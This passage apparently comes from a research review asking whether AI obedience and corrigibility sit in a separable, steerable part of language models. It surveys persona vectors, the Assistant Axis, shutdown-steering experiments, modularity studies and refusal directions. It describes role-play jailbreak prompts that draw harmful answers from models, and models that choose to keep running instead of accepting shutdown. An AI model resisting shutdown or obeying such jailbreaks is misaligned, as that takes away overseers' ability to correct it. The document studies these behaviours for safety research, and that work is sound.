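If a network stores a compact concept close to obedience, it might keep that concept in a part that someone could find and adjust. The evidence for this view is mostly indirect, so this section relies on proxies: character traits, choices about shutdown, refusal, and a range of language and reasoning tasks. Researchers can change a language model's character by adding one vector to its activations, and a few have tried to steer models towards accepting shutdown in a similar way. Other studies find that networks use largely different neurons, or different directions, for different kinds of thinking.

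### How researchers extract a character trait

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents one of the model's character traits. Researchers find it by subtracting one average activation from another, much as they find a refusal direction, but they average over the model's own answers.

Suppose the trait is altruism. The researcher writes system prompts in pairs, telling the model to be altruistic in one and selfish in the other, and asks it the same questions under each. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five versions of each prompt and 20 questions per trait. Some answers don't show the intended trait, so researchers often filter them out. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism in the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5, a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100. A pair of answers counts only if the altruistic one scores at least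 50 and the other scores less.

The researcher then runs the answers through the model and records the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of each answer. The layer is usually in the middle of the network or somewhat later, where steering tends to work best. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits in open-weight models. It subtracts the mean for answers that do not show a trait from the mean for answers that do.

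This method would be awkward to apply to obedience itself. A model that answers defiantly because its system prompt told it to is still obeying an instruction. The compliant and defiant answers would both come from a model that was following its system prompt, so the subtraction would cancel the disposition they share. The resulting vector would represent playing an obedient or defiant role towards the user. Researchers could avoid this by comparing answers in which the model did and did not follow the same instruction, with no prompt about its character.

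### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to map the characters a model can play and to find where its usual helpful assistant lies among them. They studied three post-trained open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, ranging from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and gave each role five system prompts. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers. They also collected 1,200 answers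 from the model in its default character, using either no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself".

This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Four of these directions, called principal components, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles in Gemma. The same share took eight components in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The space of characters is therefore fairly compact, since the activations of these networks have thousands of dimensions.

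The direction of greatest variation was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lay towards one end, while evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the far end of the consultants' side, but it had intermediate positions on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis:

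Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

The researchers repeated the mapping with 240 character traits in place of roles, using paired prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait. Four directions were enough to account for 70 per cent of the variation among traits in Gemma and Qwen, and seven were enough in Llama. The vectors for traits such as "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" pointed towards the assistant end of the axis, while those for "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" pointed away from it.

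To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models along it at a middle layer. One experiment used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as economist and debugger, which the models normally played while still describing themselves as AI. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to stop describing themselves that way. Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

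Another test used 1,100 prompts designed to obtain harmful answers by giving the model a character who would provide them. Without steering, these prompts succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent for harmful questions without an assigned character. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some of the models, because the models mostly gave harmless advice on the same subject instead.

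Constant steering also changes answers that needed no correction, so Lu and colleagues tried a method called activation capping. It changes an activation only if its position on the axis is below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If h · v is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Lu and colleagues applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60 per cent. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence held up, and some settings improved it slightly.

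This is good evidence of modularity in the effect sense, because one adjustment changed one kind of behaviour without affecting several others. But it is limited to four benchmarks and to models without the step-by-step reasoning that developers now train into their leading systems.

### Obedience as a facet of the assistant's character

These results suggest one way obedience could be separable. Post-training teaches a model to play the character of an assistant, and following instructions is part of that character. If the character occupies a small region in a space of few dimensions, the model might acquire obedience along with the character's other traits, such as patience and tact. Developers could then make the model more reliably obedient by keeping it in that region. Much of the space may exist before post-training, since Lu and colleagues found nearly identical role vectors in the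 pretrained version of Gemma.

The Assistant Axis, however, doesn't measure obedience, because compliance doesn't rise or fall steadily along it. A model near the assistant end follows role-play instructions less completely, whether the role is an economist or an extremist who gives violent advice. Declining to give violent advice is compatible with obedience, since nobody had the authority to order it. But playing an economist is harmless, and a model that does so without mentioning that it is an AI is arguably following its instructions more faithfully. With stronger steering away from the assistant end, the model stops playing the economist and starts to sound like a mystic.

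The axis also leaves much of a model's behaviour unexplained. Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing demons.

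The traits closest to obedience lie along more than one direction. In Gemma and Qwen, "conscientious" is among the five traits nearest to one end of the first principal component, while "accommodating" is among the five nearest to one end of the third. An obedient assistant needs some of both traits, so obedience may combine several directions. It would still be separable if someone could shift a model along those directions together without changing much else.

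Another difficulty is that averaging over whole answers suits a manner that affects every sentence, such as sarcasm, whereas obedience depends on who gave a particular instruction. An assistant who obeys the manager and ignores the customer might have the same average manner as one who does the reverse. In ordinary conversations, the directions that distinguish roles explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the answers' content and syntax, but it could easily include information about who may instruct whom as well.

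The steady scores on instruction following don't show whether obedience is held in a separable part, because capping has no effect on an activation that is already past the threshold, as many probably are when the model answers an ordinary test question. A better test would shift the model's activations along the axis in both directions while giving it instructions from people with different amounts of authority.

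### Steering corrigibility, shutdown and refusal

A few researchers have tried to steer corrigibility directly. Rimsky and others did so with Llama 2 in work first released in 2023, which is now mainly of historical interest. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026), Rimsky's group averaged the differences in activations between positive and negative examples of a behaviour, then tested the resulting vectors on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The behaviours included corrigibility and "survival instinct". Even where such a vector works, it changes what a model writes about accepting correction, which may differ from what the model does when someone tries to correct it.

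In the best-known result of this type, Arditi and others found in 2024 that a single direction largely governs refusal in each of 13 chat models, although later researchers have found several partly distinct directions. Davaripour points out that this doesn't show that choices about shutdown depend on the same mechanism.

Davaripour's own experiment used a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters. Each shutdown scenario offered two answers, labelled A and B. One answer, STOP, accepted the shutdown, and the other, KEEP, left the process running. Some scenarios involved shutting down the model itself, and others involved shutting down another process. Half of all scenarios were controls that involved no shutdown.

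Instead of subtracting averages, Davaripour derived a direction from the model's scores for the two answers. For 24 training scenarios, Davaripour calculated which change to the activation at layer 10 would most quickly increase the score of KEEP relative to STOP:

g = gradient, with respect to h, of (score of KEEP − score of STOP)

Averaging these gradients and scaling the result to length 1 gave a direction v, so subtracting v should favour STOP. A separate classifier first estimated how likely it was that a prompt concerned shutdown. If the estimate was high enough and the model's answer was KEEP, the procedure tried five steering strengths, from 1 to 20 per cent of the activation's length. It used the weakest one that changed the answer to STOP without taking much probability away from the two permitted answers. If none met both conditions, the original answer stood.

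The procedure changed very few answers. Each scenario appeared twice, with the options reversed the second time, because language models can favour a particular letter. The answer changed from KEEP to STOP in two of the 96 held-out shutdown scenarios and two of the 40 in a smaller validation set, each time in only one of the two orders. All four scenarios were about shutting down the model itself. No answers to the control questions changed.

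The procedure did nothing when the model already preferred STOP, so these figures aren't a success rate. Still, four changes are too few to show that the model has a direction for accepting shutdown. Trying five strengths gives the method five chances to change a nearly balanced answer. Davaripour notes that separating the effect of the direction from that of the search would require comparing the method with another that had the same number of attempts.

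The clean result on the control questions also provides little evidence about whether the direction itself affects other decisions, because the classifier prevented steering on most of them. Eight control scenarios got past the classifier by mistake and their answers stayed the same, but further checks could have kept the direction from changing the final answer.

Even a large effect would have concerned only one part of corrigibility. A direction that makes a model choose STOP regardless of who asks would also make it comply with a stranger with no right to switch it off.

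### Different neurons for different kinds of thinking

A separable part for obedience is more plausible if networks tend to keep different abilities apart. Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for such separation in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

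Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". Han and colleagues estimated each MLP neuron's contribution to the answer by a method called attribution patching:

contribution = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the altered prompt) × gradient

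The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that neuron. If a neuron's activity is 2 for the plural and 0.5 for the singular, and the gradient is 0.4, its contribution is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that distinguishes "keys" from "key" but doesn't affect the verb has a contribution of 0.

For each task, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

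Attribution patching only approximates a neuron's causal role, so Han and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model performed a second task, replaced their activity with what it would have been on an altered version of the second task's prompt.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other domains |
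|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The tasks in a domain share vocabulary as well as a type of reasoning, and the shared vocabulary might have produced the same groups. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. They found only a division between language and everything else.

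Networks can therefore develop a good deal of separation by units without anyone designing it, but the separation is partial. Two equal-sized sets with an overlap of 12.9 per cent share about 23 per cent of their members, so even tasks in the same domain depend mostly on different neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6 per cent of their neurons, while sets chosen at random would share only about 0.1 per cent.

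None of the 46 tasks tests obedience. The closest are three in the social domain, two on judging norms and one on inferring social roles. These test knowledge of how people behave or ought to behave, not a disposition to do what someone says. The social neurons also had the smallest effect on other tasks in their own domain.

A few tasks elsewhere resemble a test of instruction following, because the altered prompt reverses the instruction or question. One asks for numbers in descending instead of ascending order, and another asks which of two objects is harder to stack instead of easier. If these tasks relied mainly on a dedicated set of neurons for carrying out instructions, they should have been grouped together. The grouping mostly followed subject matter instead, with sorting under formal reasoning and stacking under physical reasoning. This is only weak evidence against such neurons,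 because Han and colleagues were not looking for them. They also examined neurons only at the last token of the prompt and left out the attention heads, which would have to carry information about who gave an order.

### Modules that a rotation reveals

Looking at neurons one at a time can hide a module that lies across many of them, as in the earlier two-neuron example. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for this kind of hidden separation. They multiply an activation h by a matrix Q and divide the result into a block for each of two functions and a remainder:

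Qh = (block A, block B, remainder)

The comparison covers three levels of freedom for the matrix Q. At the strictest level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons. A looser level also lets Q rotate the coordinates, which preserves all lengths and angles. The loosest level allows any invertible matrix, with a limit on how much more it can stretch some directions than others, so the directions for the two functions need not be perpendicular.

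Saha and colleagues tested the idea most directly on small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. In one task the network had to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in another it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They removed each block in turn and calculated an index of how selectively the removals damaged one task and spared the other. In networks whose neurons use the tanh function, which limits activity to between −1 and 1, selecting neurons by how much they varied with each task gave an index of 0.00. Searching for a better division of the neurons raised it only to 0.08, while rotation raised it to 0.37 and the loosest kind of matrix raised it to 0.47. Networks that had appeared to have no modules were therefore partly modular when divided by direction instead of by neuron.

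In language models, they looked for separate blocks for syntax and semantics. A paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning but changes its form, while a sentence built on the same grammatical template with different words does the reverse. Saha and colleagues trained Q on such pairs. They then took new sentences and checked whether each one's nearest neighbours in the syntax block shared its grammar, and whether those in the semantics block shared its meaning. Their measure for syntax is:

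selectivity = (success of the syntax block − success of the semantics block) ÷ success of the syntax block

Here, a block succeeds when it finds the one sentence with the same grammar as the original among 70 others related to the original by meaning. A selectivity of 0 means both blocks do equally well, and 1 means the semantics block never succeeds. The measure for semantics swaps the two blocks and the two kinds of sentence. The figures below are for Pythia 410M, a small open language model, according to the caption of Saha and colleagues' table, but their text attributes it to GPT-2 XL.

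| What Q may do | Syntax, nearest neighbour | Syntax, ten nearest | Semantics, nearest neighbour | Semantics, ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Rotate | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Any invertible matrix within the limit | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement comes from rotation, and the loosest level adds little. If obedience is similar, failing to find neurons devoted to it would be weak evidence against its being held in a separable part.

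Syntax and semantics are very different from obedience, however, and this test shows only that information about them is separable. Saha and colleagues did not remove either block from a language model to see whether its handling of grammar or meaning suffered. They ran such removal tests only on the recurrent networks, and describe behavioural tests as a natural next step. They also acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, which makes it easier to match sentences by meaning.

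### Evidence for a more distributed organisation

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found much less separation. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and the related model Vicuna. They pruned parts of each model and observed how its performance changed on different datasets. This let them link components of the network to the datasets, and so to the cognitive skills the datasets require.

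Groups of closely connected components had distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills did not group into the usual categories of cognitive science, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues then retrained only the components linked to a group of skills. This changed the weights more than retraining a random selection of the same size, but the model was not clearly more accurate. Retraining the whole model gave the best accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues compare this organisation to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised parts depend heavily on one another, and contrast it with the more localised human brain.

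The disagreement with Han and colleagues arises partly because they examined individual neurons, while Bhandari and colleagues examined larger components, which could contain separate neurons for two different skills. The models also differ. Those in the 46-task study are newer, and a task counted only if the model performed well on it.

The two studies also use different senses of "modular". Disrupting neurons shows which ones the model currently relies on, while retraining shows which weights can learn a skill, and these may include many that did not serve it before. Both results could therefore be correct for the same model. The result of Bhandari and colleagues suggests that finding the part that serves a skill doesn't necessarily identify the best weights to train, which is discouraging for a developer who wants to improve obedience by retraining.

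### How much freedom to allow in the search

Saha and colleagues found more modularity when they allowed more complicated matrices, and a possible next step is to allow non-linear maps as well. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a search for modularity can always succeed if there is no limit on the map.

Their proof concerns a method for showing that a network implements a particular algorithm. For obedience, the algorithm might check whether the speaker is in charge and whether the order is within the speaker's authority, and comply if both are true. The researcher looks for a reversible map from the network's activations to new coordinates, with a separate group of coordinates for the result of each check. To test the map, the researcher runs the network on an order from the manager and on the same order from a customer,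 copies the "speaker" coordinates from one run into the other, converts the coordinates back into activations, and lets the network finish. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm across many such swaps, the network appears to contain the algorithm.

According to the theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a map that passes this test exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

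- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The reason is roughly that the map can act as a lookup table. Since every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and assign it whatever values the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, so the map itself implements the algorithm, regardless of what the network does.

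Sutter and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such maps in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". Non-linear maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm for this task to untrained Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter version began to perform the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

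The proof doesn't undermine persona vectors or the results of Saha and colleagues, since both use linear methods. But if a network stores the relation between a speaker and their authority in a non-linear form, a linear search could miss it and make obedience look more entangled than it is. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A researcher who claims to have found a separable part for obedience should therefore at least run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, the original finding is no evidence that the trained network stores obedience in that form.

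## The view that obedience is assembled from many specific parts

A network could follow instructions reliably without having any part that deals with instructions in general. A bakery assistant might hold back reserved cakes, wash his hands and lock up whenever the manager tells him to, but do so out of three separate habits. He would look obedient without having any general tendency to obey. To make him more obedient, the manager would have to work on each habit separately, and the assistant might not know how to respond to a new kind of order.

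The evidence for this view comes from experiments on two proxies for obedience, refusal and following instructions about the form or content of a text. None of the experiments compares how networks respond to the same instruction from people with different authority, so they don't show how networks recognise who may make a request.

### General and specialist probes

Heo and others reported in 2025 that language models have an "instruction-following dimension" that predicts whether a model will comply. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (2026), Rocchetti and Ferrara looked for a general signal of this kind across nine tasks in three small instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters), Gemma 2 (two billion) and Qwen 2.5 (half a billion). Three tasks require a certain number of characters, a certain number of words or JSON format. Two require the text to include or avoid a given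 word. The other four specify its topic, sentiment, register (formal or informal) or toxicity.

For each task, Rocchetti and Ferrara collected answers, half of which did what the prompt asked. They ran each prompt and answer through a model, recorded the activations and trained probes on them to tell successes from failures. They trained specialist probes on one task each and general probes on all nine. If a network represents compliance in the same way whatever the task, the general probes should match the specialist ones. The table gives mean accuracy over all layers, positions and types of probe, where guessing would score 0.5.

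| Probe | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Avoiding a word | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JSON format | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Word count | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Register | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Including a word | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| General, all nine tasks | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

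The general probe does worse than the average specialist, by 0.07 in Gemma, 0.04 in Llama and 0.08 in Qwen. Rocchetti and Ferrara write that it consistently does worse than the specialists, but it beats the topic specialist in all three models. When they compared probes layer by layer, the general probe never reached the specialists' best accuracy.

Some specialist probes may have detected something other than compliance. The probes for character count, word count, JSON and avoiding a word scored above 0.9 within the first few layers, where a network has done little more than encode the words. A probe for JSON could do well by detecting curly brackets. No such clue works for all nine tasks, so the general probe would score lower even if the network also had a common signal of compliance.

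Rocchetti and Ferrara next tested each specialist on the other tasks. Transfer was mostly weak, with some exceptions. Llama's topic probe, for example, scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a word.

They also removed the information behind one probe and measured how much another probe suffered. To do this, they trained a linear probe on the first task, projected its direction out of the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated these steps until accuracy fell below 0.55. The loss for the second task's probe is:

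normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − 0.5)

If a probe falls from 0.9 to 0.7, it loses 0.2 of its 0.4 advantage over guessing, or half. Removing one probe's information usually had little effect on the others, and when one probe did depend on another, the reverse was often not true. Removing the general probe's information barely affected most of the specialist probes.

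That last result is the study's strongest evidence against a shared component, because specialist probes that relied on one should have performed worse. However, it shows only what information the probes used. Rocchetti and Ferrara did not check whether a model that had lost this information could still write in JSON. Their results therefore describe how networks register that a text meets a requirement, which is closer to recognising compliance than to being disposed to comply.

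The pattern of similarities between tasks also varied from model to model. The word-avoidance task grouped with the toxicity task in all three, perhaps because both involve keeping something out. But character count grouped with the other tasks about form in only two models, and in Llama it did not group with any other task. If obedience consists of specific parts, a list of one model's parts may be of little use for another.

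The general probe came closest to matching the specialist probes in Llama, the largest of the three models. The directions behind Llama's probes were also mostly inactive in ordinary text written without an instruction, whereas Qwen's were often more active in such text than during the tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara think that larger models organise their separate skills better, but these results could also mean that larger models develop a more general signal. Three models from three different families aren't enough to settle the question, and leading models are now far larger than any of these.

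### Whether the network plans to comply

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tracked accuracy over the course of an answer. It stayed near 0.5 between the end of the prompt and the first word, rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 during the answer, and peaked at the token that marks its end. They conclude that models check compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the models being probed had not written the answers. Rocchetti and Ferrara gathered them in advance from four language models and various text collections. Before the first word of an answer, the network had processed only the prompt, so the probe could not determine from its activations whether the stored answer was right, even if the network had planned a perfect answer of its own.

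The high accuracy during the answer is more informative, although it doesn't show that the network uses this information to correct itself. A fairer test of planning would be to have each model write its own answers and use its activations before the first word to predict whether the answer will comply. Rocchetti and Ferrara cite work by Stolfo and others that suggests such predictions are possible.

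### Copying weights instead of activations

Researchers often use activation patching to find the components that produce a behaviour. They copy a component's activity from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes. But the output can change even when the component only passes on what other components have computed.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find which components store what a model learned in post-training. They copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into the pretrained model it was made from. If the pretrained model then responds to an instruction more like the tuned model, those weights hold part of what post-training added.

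To measure the response, they average the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without an instruction, which gives a direction v. They then compare each model's activation with v:

restored share = (similarity after copying − similarity in the pretrained model) ÷ (similarity in the tuned model − similarity in the pretrained model)

Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in the pretrained model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after copying one neuron. The restored share is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, so this neuron's weights account for a fifth of the gap.

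Sun and colleagues applied the method to six kinds of instruction from IFEval: avoid commas, add a title, divide the text into sections, highlight a certain number of passages, put the answer in quotation marks, and write in capitals. They left out the other kinds because their directions were too weak to analyse reliably. The sample therefore favours instructions that a network represents along a clear direction. Most of the results come from a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, with further tests on larger Llama models.

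For writing in capitals, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone in the pretrained model recovered little. Disabling the early neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer a sequence of three stages:

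- **Source:** neurons in early layers detect the instruction and start to form a signal about it.
- **Routing:** attention heads in middle layers gather this signal and pass it on.
- **Execution:** neurons in later layers turn the signal into words.

Other measurements support this account. The important heads attended much more to the words of the instruction than they did in the pretrained model. Sun and colleagues traced back from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them, and found on average 34 to 37 per cent of the neurons that weight patching had identified. The early neurons seem to work as a group. Disabling a fairly small set of them could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

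### A shared template with different parts

All six kinds of instruction showed the same division between neurons and heads, but the most important neurons and heads only partly overlapped between kinds. Sun and colleagues took the 2,000 most important early neurons for one kind of instruction, restored them in the pretrained model and tested it on all six. Performance usually recovered most on the kind used to select the neurons, and somewhat on others. They conclude that the network has a common template, which it fills in with partly task-specific components.

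This position falls between the view that obedience is a single component and the view that it is a set of unrelated habits. A network might handle every instruction through the same steps but draw on different knowledge for each, much as a bakery assistant hears, remembers and acts on every order but needs to know different things to fill each one. A developer who knew these shared steps would know which layers to look in, but would still have to search separately for each kind of instruction.

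The template may not be specific to instructions, however. Whatever the task, transformers build up information in early layers, move it between tokens with attention heads and choose words in late layers, so answering a factual question might involve the same three stages. Applying weight patching to an ability that involves no instructions would show how much of the template is specific to instruction following.

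The search is also slow. Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days on three graphics cards. An approximation based on gradients took 28 seconds, but only about half of its top thousand neurons were also in the full search's top thousand.

The weights involved in instruction following may be partly separable, even without a single component for it. Restoring only the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons gave the pretrained models a substantial part of the tuned models' performance. Sun and colleagues also used their scores to merge a model tuned for programming with one tuned for instructions, favouring whichever model's version of a component scored higher. The merged model scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of the two models' weights, and about the same on general knowledge. This gives some support to modularity by parameters, with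 many small parts instead of one.

### Where reading ends and execution begins

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) looked for the layer at which a model stops reading an instruction and starts to carry it out. In one task, the prompt lists "fruit: mango" and "metal: iron" and asks for the fruit. They ran the model on this prompt and on a version that asks for the metal, then copied the residual stream at the keyword from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

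In early layers, this usually changed the answer from "mango" to "iron". After a certain layer, called the onset, it had almost no effect. The other tasks were to name the person who had suggested going to a certain place and to give the first or last letter of a word. All three Llama models tested, with one, three and eight billion parameters, had an onset, but its depth varied with the task and the model.

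Pola and Balasubramanian then combined the tasks, so that a model had to find, for example, who wanted to go to the beach and then name that person's pet. The boundary stayed at about the same depth. They conclude that the model has determined what to do by this depth and doesn't need to return to the instruction for the extra step.

The experiment shows that later computation no longer depends on the keyword's own activations. The network may have begun to carry out the instruction, or attention heads may only have copied the keyword's information to other tokens, as in Sun and colleagues' routing stage. Two tasks with the same onset could also use entirely different components at that depth.

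Pola and Balasubramanian also copied activations at the last token before the answer. This had almost no effect in layers before the onset, but in later layers it sometimes changed the answer. The network had therefore begun to use the instruction before writing anything, at least when the answer was a single word. It is still unclear whether the network also plans how to meet a requirement over several paragraphs.

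These tasks involve obedience only in a minimal sense. The keyword selects which item to report, as it would in an ordinary question, and nothing in the tasks would prompt a refusal. Pola and Balasubramanian also note that they did not test long prompts or questions that need outside knowledge.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

An obedient system still has to refuse orders that nobody has the authority to give. It also refuses when it lacks the knowledge or ability to comply, and the two kinds of refusal needn't share a mechanism. As described earlier, Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had similar effects.

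These directions differ by more than sampling noise. When Joad and colleagues recalculated a direction from different prompts of the same kind, the results had an average cosine similarity above 0.95. The eleven directions also fell into two groups, one for refusals on grounds of safety or policy, including mistaken refusals, and one for refusals of requests that were unclear, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

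The similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between kinds might suggest that all refusals share a component, but the way Joad and colleagues calculated them could produce such values by itself. For most kinds, they subtracted the average activation for the same pool of harmless prompts. Let a and b be the average activations for two kinds of refusal and c the average for the harmless prompts. Suppose that all three have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so that the two kinds have nothing in common. Then:

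cosine of (a − c) and (b − c) = (c · c) ÷ (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The similarity comes entirely from c. A similarity of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a common refusal component when the directions share a comparison group. The refusals may still have something in common, since real averages are unlikely to be perpendicular.

Steering gives better evidence, but the results depend on how strongly it is applied. At the strength Joad and colleagues chose for Gemma, the model refused nearly everything whichever direction they used, which left little room to see differences. At about a third of that strength, it refused between 91 and 99 per cent of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless ones ranged from 38 per cent for directions such as "incomplete request" to 82 per cent for "unqualified advice". All the directions therefore push the model towards refusal, some more strongly than others.

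The directions also affect what the model says when it refuses. Joad and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons steered models gave for refusing harmful requests. When they steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it cited its limits as an AI in every refusal. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, it said the request was unclear in 76 per cent of refusals. Llama's reasons were less consistent, and it most often cited safety when steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as human.

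### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the eleven kinds of refusal have in common. In each of three layers of Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active for prompts the model refused than for harmless prompts it answered. They kept the top 1,000 for each kind. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all eleven lists. Others appeared in only one or a few, and some of these matched a style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

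The result is consistent with a shared core with specific parts around it, but the count may overstate the size of the core. Only a few features are active at a time, so fewer than 1,000 may have distinguished the two sets of prompts. The rest of each list would then be features that did not distinguish the two sets, and a sorting program could easily put the same ones in every list. The shared pool of harmless prompts would also make the lists more alike.

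Joad and colleagues steered the model with just ten features per kind. These increased refusals much more reliably than random features did, so at least some of the highest-ranked features are connected to refusal. But some features seemed to have several meanings. When a language model labelled the features from example prompts, it linked one to harmful public messages in a mixed dataset and to unsupported types of input in another dataset. A feature that appears in every list could therefore be broad or ambiguous rather than represent refusal itself.

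### What refusals for different reasons share

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoid the problem of a common comparison group. They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in a similar form. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it asks about something that doesn't exist and another because it asks for something sensitive or harmful. The other two prompts are closely matched versions of these, one for each, that the model should answer. They kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters, each before and after extra training in both kinds of refusal.

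They calculated one direction from the knowledge pairs and another from the safety pairs. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. This is better evidence of a shared component than the similarities between the eleven kinds, because each of these two directions has its own comparison group.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the average of the two and a part perpendicular to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These figures follow directly from the cosine similarity:

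common part = √((1 + cosine) ÷ 2)

They therefore add no new evidence and make the overlap look larger than it is. A cosine similarity of 0.5 would still give a common part of 0.87.

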